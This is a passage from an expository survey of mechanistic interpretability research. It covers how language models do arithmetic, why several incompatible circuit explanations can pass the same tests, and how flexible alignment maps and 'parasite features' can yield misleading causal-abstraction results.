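| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

The helix works very well for addition and subtraction. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the result is not just due to the flexibility of the curve. On three of the other tasks, the helix did worse than the summary that assumes nothing about numbers, and the models probably use additional structure there.

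Kantamneni and Tegmark go further and conclude that all three models use the clock algorithm, mainly because a helix for a + b appears at the last token before the answer. This is good evidence of what the models compute but not of how they compute it, because a pizza network also ends up with the cosine and sine of a + b, scaled by a factor that depends on a − b.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had reached a different conclusion by examining individual neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama models. They first found a circuit that accounts for 96% of the performance on simple arithmetic. In its later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough to produce correct answers. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and raise the logits of answers that fit it. For 226 − 68, one active neuron raises the logits of all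 results between 150 and 180. Others respond to different patterns that also fit 158, so the correct answer ends up with the highest logit. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, and argue that the models neither follow a single coherent algorithm nor memorise each sum.

The researchers could assign 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. A neuron qualified if the inputs that activated it overlapped enough with those the heuristic predicts. The researchers had drawn up the list of types after looking at the neurons, which partly explains the high percentage.

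The two accounts are more similar than their titles suggest. A neuron that favours every result ending in 8 follows a heuristic, but it is also periodic, with period 10. In small networks, too, each neuron is consistent with many answers, and only the combination of neurons identifies one. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes addition in a language model similarly, as parallel computations that give an unambiguous answer only when combined.

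*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identifies 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that perform addition. They form clusters, each of which computes the sum for one period. A model that adds this way may not need a separate variable for carrying a one, which could be why the methods in the MIB benchmark had trouble finding one. The same 28 neurons also work out dates and times. When asked for the month six months after August, the model uses its ordinary base-10 addition rather than a circle with twelve positions, as the mechanism found in small networks would suggest.

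## Can incompatible explanations of one network all pass the tests?

Two teams disagreed about how neural networks multiply permutations. A better experiment may not settle a disagreement like this, because several explanations may pass every test that both sides accept. An explanation is "identifiable", to use a term from statistics, if it is the only one that fits the evidence and meets the stated criteria. Méloux and colleagues looked for failures of identifiability in networks so small that they could list almost every candidate explanation.

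### Two algorithms in one network

They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Logic gates can compute XOR in many ways. Two simple ones, for inputs x and y, are:

- P = x OR y, Q = x AND y, output = P AND NOT Q
- R = x AND NOT y, S = y AND NOT x, output = R OR S

Working from the network to the algorithm, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR without error. For each neuron in these circuits, they looked for logic gates whose values they could read off its activations. This produced far too many consistent interpretations to choose from, whether we use the 25 shown in the paper's summary diagram or the average of 535.8 per circuit reported in its text, which comes to more than 45,000 in all.

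Working from the algorithm to the network, they tested only two of the 56 algorithms that a network of this depth could implement. They found 159 mappings from the algorithms' variables to neurons that had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, with at least one for both algorithms.

A hand-made network shows how this can happen. It has three neurons in its first layer and two in its second:

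a = x,  s = x + y,  q = max(0, x + y − 1)

r = max(0, a − q),  t = max(0, s − a − q)

It outputs 1 if r + t is above 0.5.

| x, y | a | s | q | r | t | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher proposes that a and s together hold P and that q holds Q. With (1, 0) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source, the algorithm takes Q = 1 from the source and its output changes from 1 to 0. Copying q = 1 into the network sets r and t to 0, so the network's output also changes to 0. The algorithm and the network agree on every other exchange too, so the IIA is 100%. Another researcher who proposes that r holds R and t holds S also gets 100%.

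IIA can't distinguish the two proposals because it tests each one only at the neurons that proposal names. The score doesn't fall when the P–Q algorithm leaves out the second layer or the R–S algorithm leaves out the first.

The totals probably overstate the number of serious rivals. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they posit different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. That definition would include the two accounts of the hand-made network, although one could combine them into a single longer account. The 85 circuits also did not have to be minimal, so some may differ only in parts that do nothing. But choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

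### Network size and number of tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with other simple logic gates and with hidden layers of two to five neurons. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit figures are underestimates because the researchers examined only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

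Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because sharing neurons among tasks leaves less spare capacity, but the reduction stopped at about four gates. This offers some hope for language models, which perform many tasks, but they also have far more parts.

The researchers could not search a large network completely, so they looked for a counterexample. They trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and searched only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

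### Why several explanations fit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two causes of non-identifiability. Underspecification means the observations are too limited to distinguish between the many explanations a method allows. For example, a probe on the adding network can read off a + b or b + c equally well. Overdetermination means the network contains several pathways, each sufficient for the behaviour.

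For underspecification, the paper recommends allowing fewer explanations, for instance by limiting a probe's capacity or preferring simpler accounts. This makes the answer more definite, but the restriction is an assumption rather than a finding. For overdetermination, the paper recommends testing the network further, usually with more targeted interventions.

An example from the paper shows why preferring simpler circuits doesn't resolve overdetermination. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two neurons, m and n, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. Three circuits reproduce the network's behaviour when everything outside them is set to zero: m alone, n alone, and both together. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the pair, which is the only complete account, and leaves m and n tied. Any choice between them would be arbitrary, because swapping the two neurons leaves the network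 unchanged.

Both explanations fail under a further kind of intervention. If a researcher sets m to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that includes only n predicts 0. Setting n to 1 instead refutes the explanation that includes only m. Adding tests can shrink the set of explanations that pass them all, but cannot enlarge it.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) is optimistic about such cases because researchers can rerun a model on the same input as often as they like and test a different representation each time. If they find that two pathways can each produce the behaviour, that finding itself explains the behaviour. This is right about m and n, where we know which intervention to try. But in a language model, a backup pathway may operate only on some inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal it.

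In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) searched for such alternatives in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each question required two facts. For one about *The Lion King*, the answer was "Scar" and the intermediate answer was the main character, "Simba". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched in their activations from a simpler question that asked only for the intermediate answer. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

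Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the preferred answer. This was more common when the model had been less sure of the correct answer (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the results. In the other 11 cases, any two effective subsets shared at least one neuron, so overdetermination is common in these models but not universal.

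### What an experiment can certify

A researcher can show that some set of three attention heads suffices by finding one set that works. Showing that no smaller set suffices is much harder, because the researcher has to rule out every head on its own and every pair.

Removing parts one at a time is no substitute. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a counterexample in which three units each hold the input x, a number between 0 and 1, and the output adds two of them and subtracts the other:

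output = u − v + w = x

Removing u gives 0, removing v gives 2x, and removing w gives 0, so every unit looks indispensable when removed alone. But removing u and v together leaves w, which equals x, the network's original output.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out how many interventions such claims require. In their main tests, a set of heads suffices if replacing its outputs with those from another prompt makes the model prefer that prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. The minimum average number of interventions needed to certify a true claim is

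N = ln(1/α) / D

Here α is the permitted risk of certifying a false claim, and D is the average information that one intervention provides against the closest case in which the claim is false. At α = 5%, a set that succeeds 98% of the time needs at least about 58 interventions. A set that succeeds 91% of the time needs about 5,200, because D shrinks roughly with the square of the distance between the success rate and the threshold.

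He and colleagues registered 223 claims about sufficient sets in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters and certified 220 of them, using 32 to about 45,000 interventions each. Ruling out each individual head in a model as a sufficient set took about 1,000 interventions. Ruling out every pair took 100,000 to 300,000, because a model had 56,280 to 165,600 pairs. In 6 of the 16 model-task combinations, they certified the exact size of the smallest sufficient set.

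Researchers usually estimate a circuit's accuracy on a batch of prompts and compare it with a threshold. This is riskier because it tends to select whichever circuit was luckiest on those prompts. When He and colleagues set the threshold half a percentage point above the best circuit's true accuracy, so none should have passed, a circuit still passed 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

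The smallest set of heads was sometimes unique. In five models with the architecture of GPT-2 small that differed only in their random starting weights, exactly one pair of heads sufficed for the Mary-and-John task. OpenAI's GPT-2 small needed three heads. A narrow enough question can therefore have a unique answer. But a certified pair shows only where a researcher can switch the model's answer, not what algorithm produced it. A set that narrowly misses the threshold may also matter almost as much.

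### Stating the assumptions

A successful test can also leave open what its result means. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result carried over to new questions. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly constant across questions. Setting them to zero had mainly removed a constant offset, so the 27% drop did not show that the neurons carry information about the capital.

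Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, summarise the problem as "Validation is not identification." A score such as faithfulness or IIA validates an explanation by showing that it fits the results of some interventions, but identification requires reasons why those results support this explanation rather than another. A researcher using activation patching, for example, may be assuming that the circuit includes every relevant pathway, that patching doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway, and that the chosen measure captures the behaviour of interest.

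Lin and Liu propose that papers follow a convention from econometrics, where authors who claim a causal effect state the assumptions behind it. An interpretability paper would:

1. say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim;
2. name the strategy that supports the claim;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section;
4. test each core assumption, show how sensitive the results are to it, or say what would count against it;
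5. explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

Their audit of ten well-known papers found none with a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed the assumptions partially and four not at all. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the two issues, and three separated them incompletely. The two that separated them clearly were mainly critiques of existing methods.

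A larger audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated section, but its two raters read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they could not have seen one in the main text. The count of papers that substituted validation for identification was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the raters' disagreements. The raters agreed about the disclosure of assumptions for only 57% of the papers. The ten-paper audit is better evidence because it covered the main texts, though one person did the rating and the sample was not random.

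The audit may also be too strict about form. It records no test that could have refuted the claims in the original study of the Mary-and-John circuit. But in that study, Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would expose missing pathways, and they reported the large gaps they found. This search tested an identification assumption, although the study didn't call it that. Lin and Liu acknowledge that a required section could become boilerplate, and they ask reviewers to look for substantive assumptions rather than a completed checklist.

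### Comparing networks without interpreting them

If many descriptions fit one network, it may be easier to tell whether two networks work the same way than to say how either one works. Sun and Toneva (2026) call this relation interpretive equivalence in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

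One way to estimate whether two networks share an algorithm is to make variants of each by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour. The next step is to check whether a network's hidden states resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other network. Resemblance is measured by how well a linear transformation can turn one set of hidden states into the other. If the two networks share an algorithm, each should resemble its own variant more in only about half the comparisons, and the score, called congruity, will be near 1. The score is 0 if a network always resembles its own variant more.

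Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and produced 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. Between networks with different algorithms, it was higher when the algorithms were more closely related, averaging 0.43 between two different sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between a sorting algorithm and a counting one.

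Among language models doing the Mary-and-John task, average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This matches earlier studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. But the families also differ in training data and other details, so a method that only detected a model's family would give much the same result. This makes the comparison weaker evidence than the results from networks with known algorithms.

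The method doesn't require researchers to write down an algorithm, but they still need a circuit to know which parts they can alter safely. The method also assumes that linear similarity between hidden states is the right standard. If these assumptions hold, a researcher could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one, but the small model's explanation still might not be unique.

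### Does uniqueness matter?

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely agrees, but adds that anyone who wants to know the network's true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. The pragmatic reply works only if the rival explanations agree on the predictions that matter to the user.

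The explanations of the network with redundant neurons m and n lead to different predictions as soon as someone tries to control it. The explanation that mentions only m reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, so a person who accepts it will disable m to stop the network from outputting 1. The network will still output 1, because n is enough to produce that output.

The two accounts of the hand-made XOR network also make different predictions. The P–Q algorithm treats (1, 0) and (0, 1) alike, since P is 1 and Q is 0 for both. If it described the whole network, exchanging any activation between these inputs would leave the output at 1. Exchanges in the first layer do leave it at 1. In the second layer, copying r = 0 from (0, 1) into the run on (1, 0) makes the output 0, as the R–S algorithm predicts. Causal scrubbing includes exchanges of this kind. IIA did not detect the difference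 because the P–Q proposal assigned nothing to the second layer. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest that an explanation should account for the parts it leaves out.

Other rival explanations seem to be compatible. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying an earlier token, varying only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits had different connections, but the models seem to handle rare and common tokens in much the same way. Connections found only with one group of tokens also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers trained to use two separate rules.

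*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reached the opposite result for GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would give compatible accounts of a model when writing the documentation that EU law requires for high-risk AI systems. Of 15,840 combinations of published analysis settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. The two most common descriptions placed the behaviour mainly in early layers (41% of circuits) and in late layers (28%). The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its connections.

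These circuits also made different predictions. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of examples, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given their accuracies. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015, so knowing where one circuit failed would barely help predict where another would.

Circuit size explains much of the contrast with Makou and colleagues. Mahale's settings produced circuits with 10 to 10,000 connections, and circuits of the least accurate sizes got only about half the examples right. Many of these circuits would therefore have failed a serious test of faithfulness. All circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same description. But two analysts using circuits of equal size would still have disagreed about the layers 27% of the time.

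## What must be assumed about how a network encodes information?

The XOR experiments found several algorithms for one network, even though they tested only groups of neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) also considers rotated axes. Allowing more ways to translate hidden states into an algorithm's variables lets researchers find more real structure, but it also lets more false hypotheses pass. If they allow every possible translation, a network that solves a task passes the test for every algorithm that solves that task.

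### Neurons, directions and other shapes

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) distinguishes three hypotheses about where a network stores a piece of information. Under the privileged bases hypothesis, the information is in particular neurons. Under the linear representation hypothesis, it is in a direction or a flat subspace of the hidden state, which may involve many neurons. Under the non-linear representation hypothesis, the encoding can take any shape. A researcher who tests an algorithm has to assume one of these hypotheses, because each permits a different class of alignment maps. Early interchange interventions exchanged whole neurons and so relied on the first hypothesis. DAS relies on the second, though the definition of causal abstraction requires neither.

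The main argument for linear encoding is that a network can use it easily. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it needs only one step to read a property encoded as a direction. Researchers have reported linear variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, syntax and much else. But as Geiger and colleagues point out in their account of computational explanation, all of this work assumes that a linear transformation will reveal the variable if it exists. The reports show that linear maps often succeed, but they don't rule out variables encoded in other ways.

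Small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, are a clear exception. When researchers trained some to repeat a sequence of symbols, the networks stored each symbol as a vector whose direction identified the symbol and whose length gave its position. No rotation of the axes turns a length into a coordinate, so DAS could not isolate the position. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no comparable case in a pretrained large language model.

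Language models place the days of the week on a circle. A circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, so a rotation can isolate it and DAS can exchange it as a single two-dimensional variable. Sutter and colleagues nevertheless count the circle as evidence against linear encoding. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn have argued that linearity depends on whether features can be added and scaled, not on how many dimensions they have. On that reading, many of the supposed counterexamples are compatible with linear encoding.

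### Any algorithm fits if any map is allowed

Sutter and colleagues proved a theorem about what happens without a restriction to linear maps. It has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be arranged in a list, even an infinite one, as texts and digital images can.
2. Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it.
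4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

If these conditions hold, then for any algorithm that solves the task there is an invertible alignment map under which the network passes every interchange intervention. An invertible map gives each hidden state its own set of new coordinates, from which the hidden state can be recovered.

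The network that adds three whole numbers illustrates the proof. Suppose its three hidden neurons copy a, b and c, and its output adds them in one step, so it never computes a partial sum. The alignment map assigns each input a unique serial number and sets all three new coordinates to that number. If [1, 3, 5] is number 17 and [4, 5, 6] is number 42, their coordinates are (17, 17, 17) and (42, 42, 42). A researcher proposes that the first coordinate holds S = a + b. This coordinate identifies the entire input, so anyone with the list of serial numbers can work out S from it.

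The researcher takes [1, 3, 5] as the base and [4, 5, 6] as the source, replaces the base's first coordinate with the source's, and gets (42, 17, 17). No input produces this combination, so the researcher is free to choose which hidden state it stands for. The algorithm predicts 9 + 5 = 14, so the map turns the combination into a hidden state on which the network outputs 14, such as (2, 2, 10). A researcher who believes that the first coordinate holds b + c needs an output of 1 + 11 = 12 and can choose (2, 2, 8) instead. Infinitely many triples add up to 14 or to 12, so the map can use a different one for each combination and remain invertible. (17, 17, 17) still stands for the base's ordinary hidden state, and the network's normal behaviour does not change.

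Both hypotheses score 100%, although the network computes neither sum. The map is a lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to be able to produce them.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second, if we ignore computer rounding. They also ran ten checks on a small trained network, each with 1,280,000 random inputs, and never found two inputs with the same hidden state. The third can fail in language models because the last layer may be too narrow to make every token the most probable, but this seems to be rare.

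Putnam and Searle argued that almost any object implements almost any computation. According to Geiger and colleagues, philosophers presumed that causal requirements would answer this argument. Interchange interventions impose a causal requirement, but the theorem shows that it is not enough to answer the argument when the mapping is unrestricted.

However, the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. Building the lookup table requires complete knowledge of the network and its inputs, which Sutter and colleagues compare to an extreme form of overfitting. Experiments are needed to determine whether researchers would ever find such a map by training one on examples.

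### Flexible maps in practice

Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as their flexible maps. A reversible network's inputs can be recovered exactly from its outputs, and adding layers or neurons makes the map more powerful. The researchers compared these maps with rotations and with maps that only select neurons.

Sutter and colleagues began with the task of judging whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. With linear maps, they confirmed the earlier finding that the separate judgements about the two pairs are available in the first layer but not in the third. With flexible maps, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was nearly perfect in every layer, so the earlier finding holds only for linear encoding. The most complex maps reached an IIA above 80% even on networks with random weights, which could not do the task.

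Even flexible maps scored only about 50%, no better than guessing, when used to test the proposal that the network stores the identity of the first object. This seems to contradict the theorem, but the map's size probably explains it. A map trained on only 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those same examples, but with 1,280,000 examples it never got above 55%, probably because it was too small to memorise so many. The task is also difficult because the network places inputs with the same answer very close together. In the third layer, the smallest distance between two such inputs averaged 0.0003, compared with 0.09 for inputs with different answers. The information about the first object survives, but in differences too small for a map of limited size to exploit.

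The second set of experiments used the Mary-and-John task and four Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. In the prompt "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the order is ABBA, so the algorithm outputs the name that appeared first, "Juana".

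Only the two larger models learn this task, but flexible maps reached an IIA of 100% on all four models before the models were trained. The maps also aligned the algorithm with the trained versions of the two smaller models (31 and 70 million parameters), which can't do the task, but less well than with the untrained versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the hidden states of these small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder to extract. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The map is trained with the correct answers and can learn to do the task itself.

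The researchers also followed the largest model through training. It began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost 100% at every stage, including before then. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model's performance did.

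Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that the linear maps were measuring something real, but they say they cannot justify it formally. They add that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so these maps, too, may have learned part of the task.

Better support for linear maps comes from networks with known algorithms. The task was to compare three pairs of objects. If A, B and C stand for a match in the first, second and third pair, the correct answer is (A and B) or (B and C), which is logically equivalent to B and (A or C). Sutter and colleagues trained one network to follow the first formula and another to follow the second, then tested each network for both formulas. The table shows the IIA with linear maps in the layer where they had placed the variables.

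| Algorithm the network follows | Test for (A and B) or (B and C) | Test for B and (A or C) |
|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | 100% | about 75% |
| B and (A or C) | about 65% | 100% |

With linear maps, the test identified the right algorithm both times. With flexible maps, all four scores were close to 100%, so the test could not distinguish which algorithm a network followed. The comparison favours linear maps partly because the researchers had trained these networks to keep each variable in its own neurons, which is the simplest kind of linear encoding. A network that had learned a curved encoding might have failed the linear test for its own algorithm.

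The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear maps may miss variables the network uses, while flexible maps find variables it does not use, and no principle determines how flexible a map should be. Researchers faced the same choice when they debated how powerful a probe should be, and Sutter and colleagues note that this debate was never resolved.

### A direction that opens an unused pathway

A rotation cannot act as a lookup table, but it can still give misleading results. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in which patching a direction has the predicted effect even though the network does not normally use that direction.

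Suppose a network takes an input x, either −1 or 1, and has three neurons with activations (x, 0, x). Its output is the third activation plus twice the second, so the first has no effect. The second activation is 0 for both inputs, so the output always equals x and comes entirely from the third neuron.

Suppose a researcher looks only at the first two neurons and patches along the direction (1, 1). The base input gives (−1, 0) and the source gives (1, 0). The difference between them is (2, 0), and the part of this difference that lies along (1, 1) is (1, 1). Adding it to the base state gives

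(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The patch switches on the second neuron, which is 0 on both inputs. The third is still at −1, so the output becomes −1 + 2 × 1 = 1, the same as for the source input. Patching in the other direction works equally well, so the IIA is 100%. But patching the first neuron alone changes nothing because the output ignores it, and patching the second alone changes nothing because its value is the same on both inputs. The first neuron distinguishes the inputs and the second can change the output, but only the patch makes the second depend on the first.

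*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) recounts the dispute that followed. Makelov and colleagues considered such directions unfaithful because they exploit the null space, the set of changes to the hidden state that don't affect the output. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a genuine representation can also lie partly in the null space. They argued too that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality.

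Another small network illustrates the first point. It stores a feature in the first of two neurons, so its states are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the next layer adds the two neurons together. We can split the feature's direction into two parts:

(1, 0) = (0.5, 0.5) + (0.5, −0.5)

The numbers in the second part of the direction add up to zero, so that part has no effect on the next layer and lies in the null space. But the network still uses the feature, so a rule that rejected every direction with a part in the null space would wrongly reject this one.

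The reply is right about that rule, but the two networks still differ in a way researchers can check. Patching the first pushes a neuron to a value that no input produces, while patching the second turns one of that network's normal states into the other. Looking for unnatural values would therefore catch this illusion, but not a patch that moves the hidden state along a direction the network does use.

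### Parasite features

Language models produce "is" or "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. Their hidden states also record whether the subject is a man or a woman, because a later pronoun may depend on it. English has no rule linking a subject's gender to the form of its verb, and a competent model does not follow one. Sutter and colleagues asked whether a linear map could still connect them, so that a female subject produces a plural verb and "The woman next to the counter" continues with "are".

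The first case is constructed so that the answer is certain. It adds one neuron to a model that handles verbs correctly. The neuron is −1 for a male subject and 1 for a female subject, and it has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one on every input. But a direction halfway between the new neuron and the model's direction for verb number can act as a variable through which gender controls the verb.

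A simplified hidden state shows what a linear map can do with this. Let g be −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and let n be −2 for a singular subject and 2 for a plural one. The model produces a plural verb if n is above 0. A man is then (−1, −2) and a woman (1, −2). The researcher describes the same state with two new coordinates:

u = g  and  v = n − 2g

For the man, u = −1 and v = −2 + 2 = 0. An interchange intervention replaces his u with the woman's, which is 1, and leaves v at 0. Translating back gives n = v + 2u = 2, so the verb becomes plural. The researcher exchanged only the gender coordinate, but grammatical number also changed because the map defines v so that holding it fixed forces n to change with g.

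The effect of exchanging one coordinate under any invertible linear map is

h(new) = h(base) + [r · (h(source) − h(base))] w

The intervention measures the difference between the two inputs along r and moves the hidden state along w. In the example, r is (1, 0) and w is (1, 2), so the intervention measures the difference in gender and mainly changes number. Under a rotation, r and w must be the same vector of length 1, so the intervention cannot amplify the difference. Here, a rotation can raise n by at most 1, from −2 to −1, which leaves the verb singular. If g were −3 and 3 instead, a rotation could raise n by 3, and the verb would become plural.

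Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. They proved that a linear map can always create one if both directions exist and the inputs within each class are similar enough that swapping them does not flip the output. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions, including that the gap between inputs along the separating direction is larger than their range along the steering direction.

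To test whether this happens in real models, the researchers used maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. These rotate the whole hidden state and then apply a linear map to two of its coordinates. In Pythia-1B, they trained the maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 others. The subject's gender gained strong control over the verb's number in many layers, more than with rotations alone.

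They repeated the experiment with two other models and measured how much an intervention raised the odds of the intended verb form, on a logarithmic scale. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best layer scored 2.83 with the more flexible maps and 2.03 with rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, the scores were 2.46 and 2.53, respectively. A score of 2.5 means the odds rose about twelvefold, so even a rotation could make gender control the verb in GPT-2 Medium.

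Nobody would propose that English verbs agree with gender, so this parasite is unlikely to mislead anyone. The second experiment concerns a hypothesis that researchers have taken seriously, that a language model adding two-digit numbers has a variable for carrying a one. In 27 + 64 = 91, the last digits add up to 11, so a one is carried. In 18 + 11 = 29, nothing is carried. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the first sum's carry with the second's should change 91 to 81.

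Rotations had failed to find the carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B, although the model adds such numbers with over 99% accuracy. The slightly more flexible maps succeeded, with the best results in layer 20. By the usual standard, this would count as discovering a variable that rotations had missed, but Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to doubt it.

First, the researchers moved the hidden state to many points in the plane they had found with the map and recorded how the answer changed. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, sentences with singular subjects lie in the region that produces singular verbs, and those with plural subjects lie in the region that produces plural ones. Sums with and without a carry are also well separated, but they all lie in a region where moving the state does not change the answer. The regions where moving the state raises or lowers the answer by 10 lie in a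 direction perpendicular to the one that separates the sums.

Second, removing the two-dimensional plane from the hidden state lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average. This is not conclusive by itself, because the drop is slightly larger than for random planes and self-repair could be hiding a bigger effect.

The third reason is the most convincing. The researchers trained new maps in which the carry should change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Each map succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. Adding 7 when the last digits exceed 9 is not a step in any sensible method of addition. If the test supports that variable as strongly as the real carry, it is very weak evidence for the real carry.

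None of this proves that Llama has no carry variable. The model could encode one non-linearly, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge. It could also add numbers without one, as the work on its 28 addition neurons suggests.

The account's weak point is the word "unrelated". Sutter and colleagues use the term informally and say it is hard to define when two directions operate independently inside a network. They suggest that two directions should usually count as unrelated if their properties have nothing to do with each other in the training data, or if moving along one direction does not affect where the other changes the output. For gender and verb number, we rely on our knowledge of English to judge the first condition. Without such knowledge, researchers may be unable to tell a parasite from an unexpected discovery.

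### Ways to restrict the maps

One proposal is to require that a map also work on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Sutter and colleagues (2025) tried this with the largest Pythia model. In their main experiments, the test sentences were new but reused names from the maps' training data. When they tested with names the maps had not been trained on, the flexible maps no longer worked on the untrained model. On the trained model, the flexible maps still scored 100%, and linear maps also did reasonably well. The maps for the untrained model had apparently learned something about particular names, as we would expect of a lookup table.

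This check is valuable, but parasite features can pass it. In one experiment, *Parasite Features* asks Llama whether the sentiment of sentences such as "The movie was excellent and pleasant" is positive or negative. It trains a map to make the answer depend on whether the sentence is about entertainment or food, then tests the map on new nouns and adjectives. Exchanging the topic raised the odds of the intended answer about 37-fold on average. The map generalised because the model does distinguish food from entertainment and does have a direction for sentiment. Exchanges between two sentences on the same topic also shifted the answer, so the map did not behave exactly like the proposed variable, but high accuracy on new words does not rule out a parasite.

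Researchers can also use knowledge of the subject matter as a check. Linguists know which properties of a subject affect the form of an English verb, so researchers can train maps for a real rule and an absurd one and compare them. With the same kind of map, the best score for real number agreement was 4.3 in Pythia-1B, while the absurd rule reached 2.83 on the same scale in Qwen. A fair comparison would test both rules in one model and give both maps the same training. Changing the carry to 7 applies the same idea to arithmetic. This check only works when researchers already know which rules are absurd.

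Researchers can also report how accuracy changes with the complexity of the map, as some have done for probes. A hypothesis that needs only a rotation would then count for more than one that needs an eight-layer network. But researchers would still have to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map.

Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps and discuss how to choose that class. One way is to allow only interventions on states that plausibly represent something. This follows a view that the philosopher Jerry Fodor summed up as "no computation without representation".

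They illustrate the problem with a circuit of two parts. The first part checks whether the first pair of objects matches. The second computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies it. No part checks the second pair by itself. But the final answer is true when both pairs match or neither does, so the final answer and the result for the first pair together determine whether the second pair matches. An invertible map can therefore replace the second part's value with a variable for whether the second pair matches, and the circuit then fits the algorithm that checks the pairs separately.

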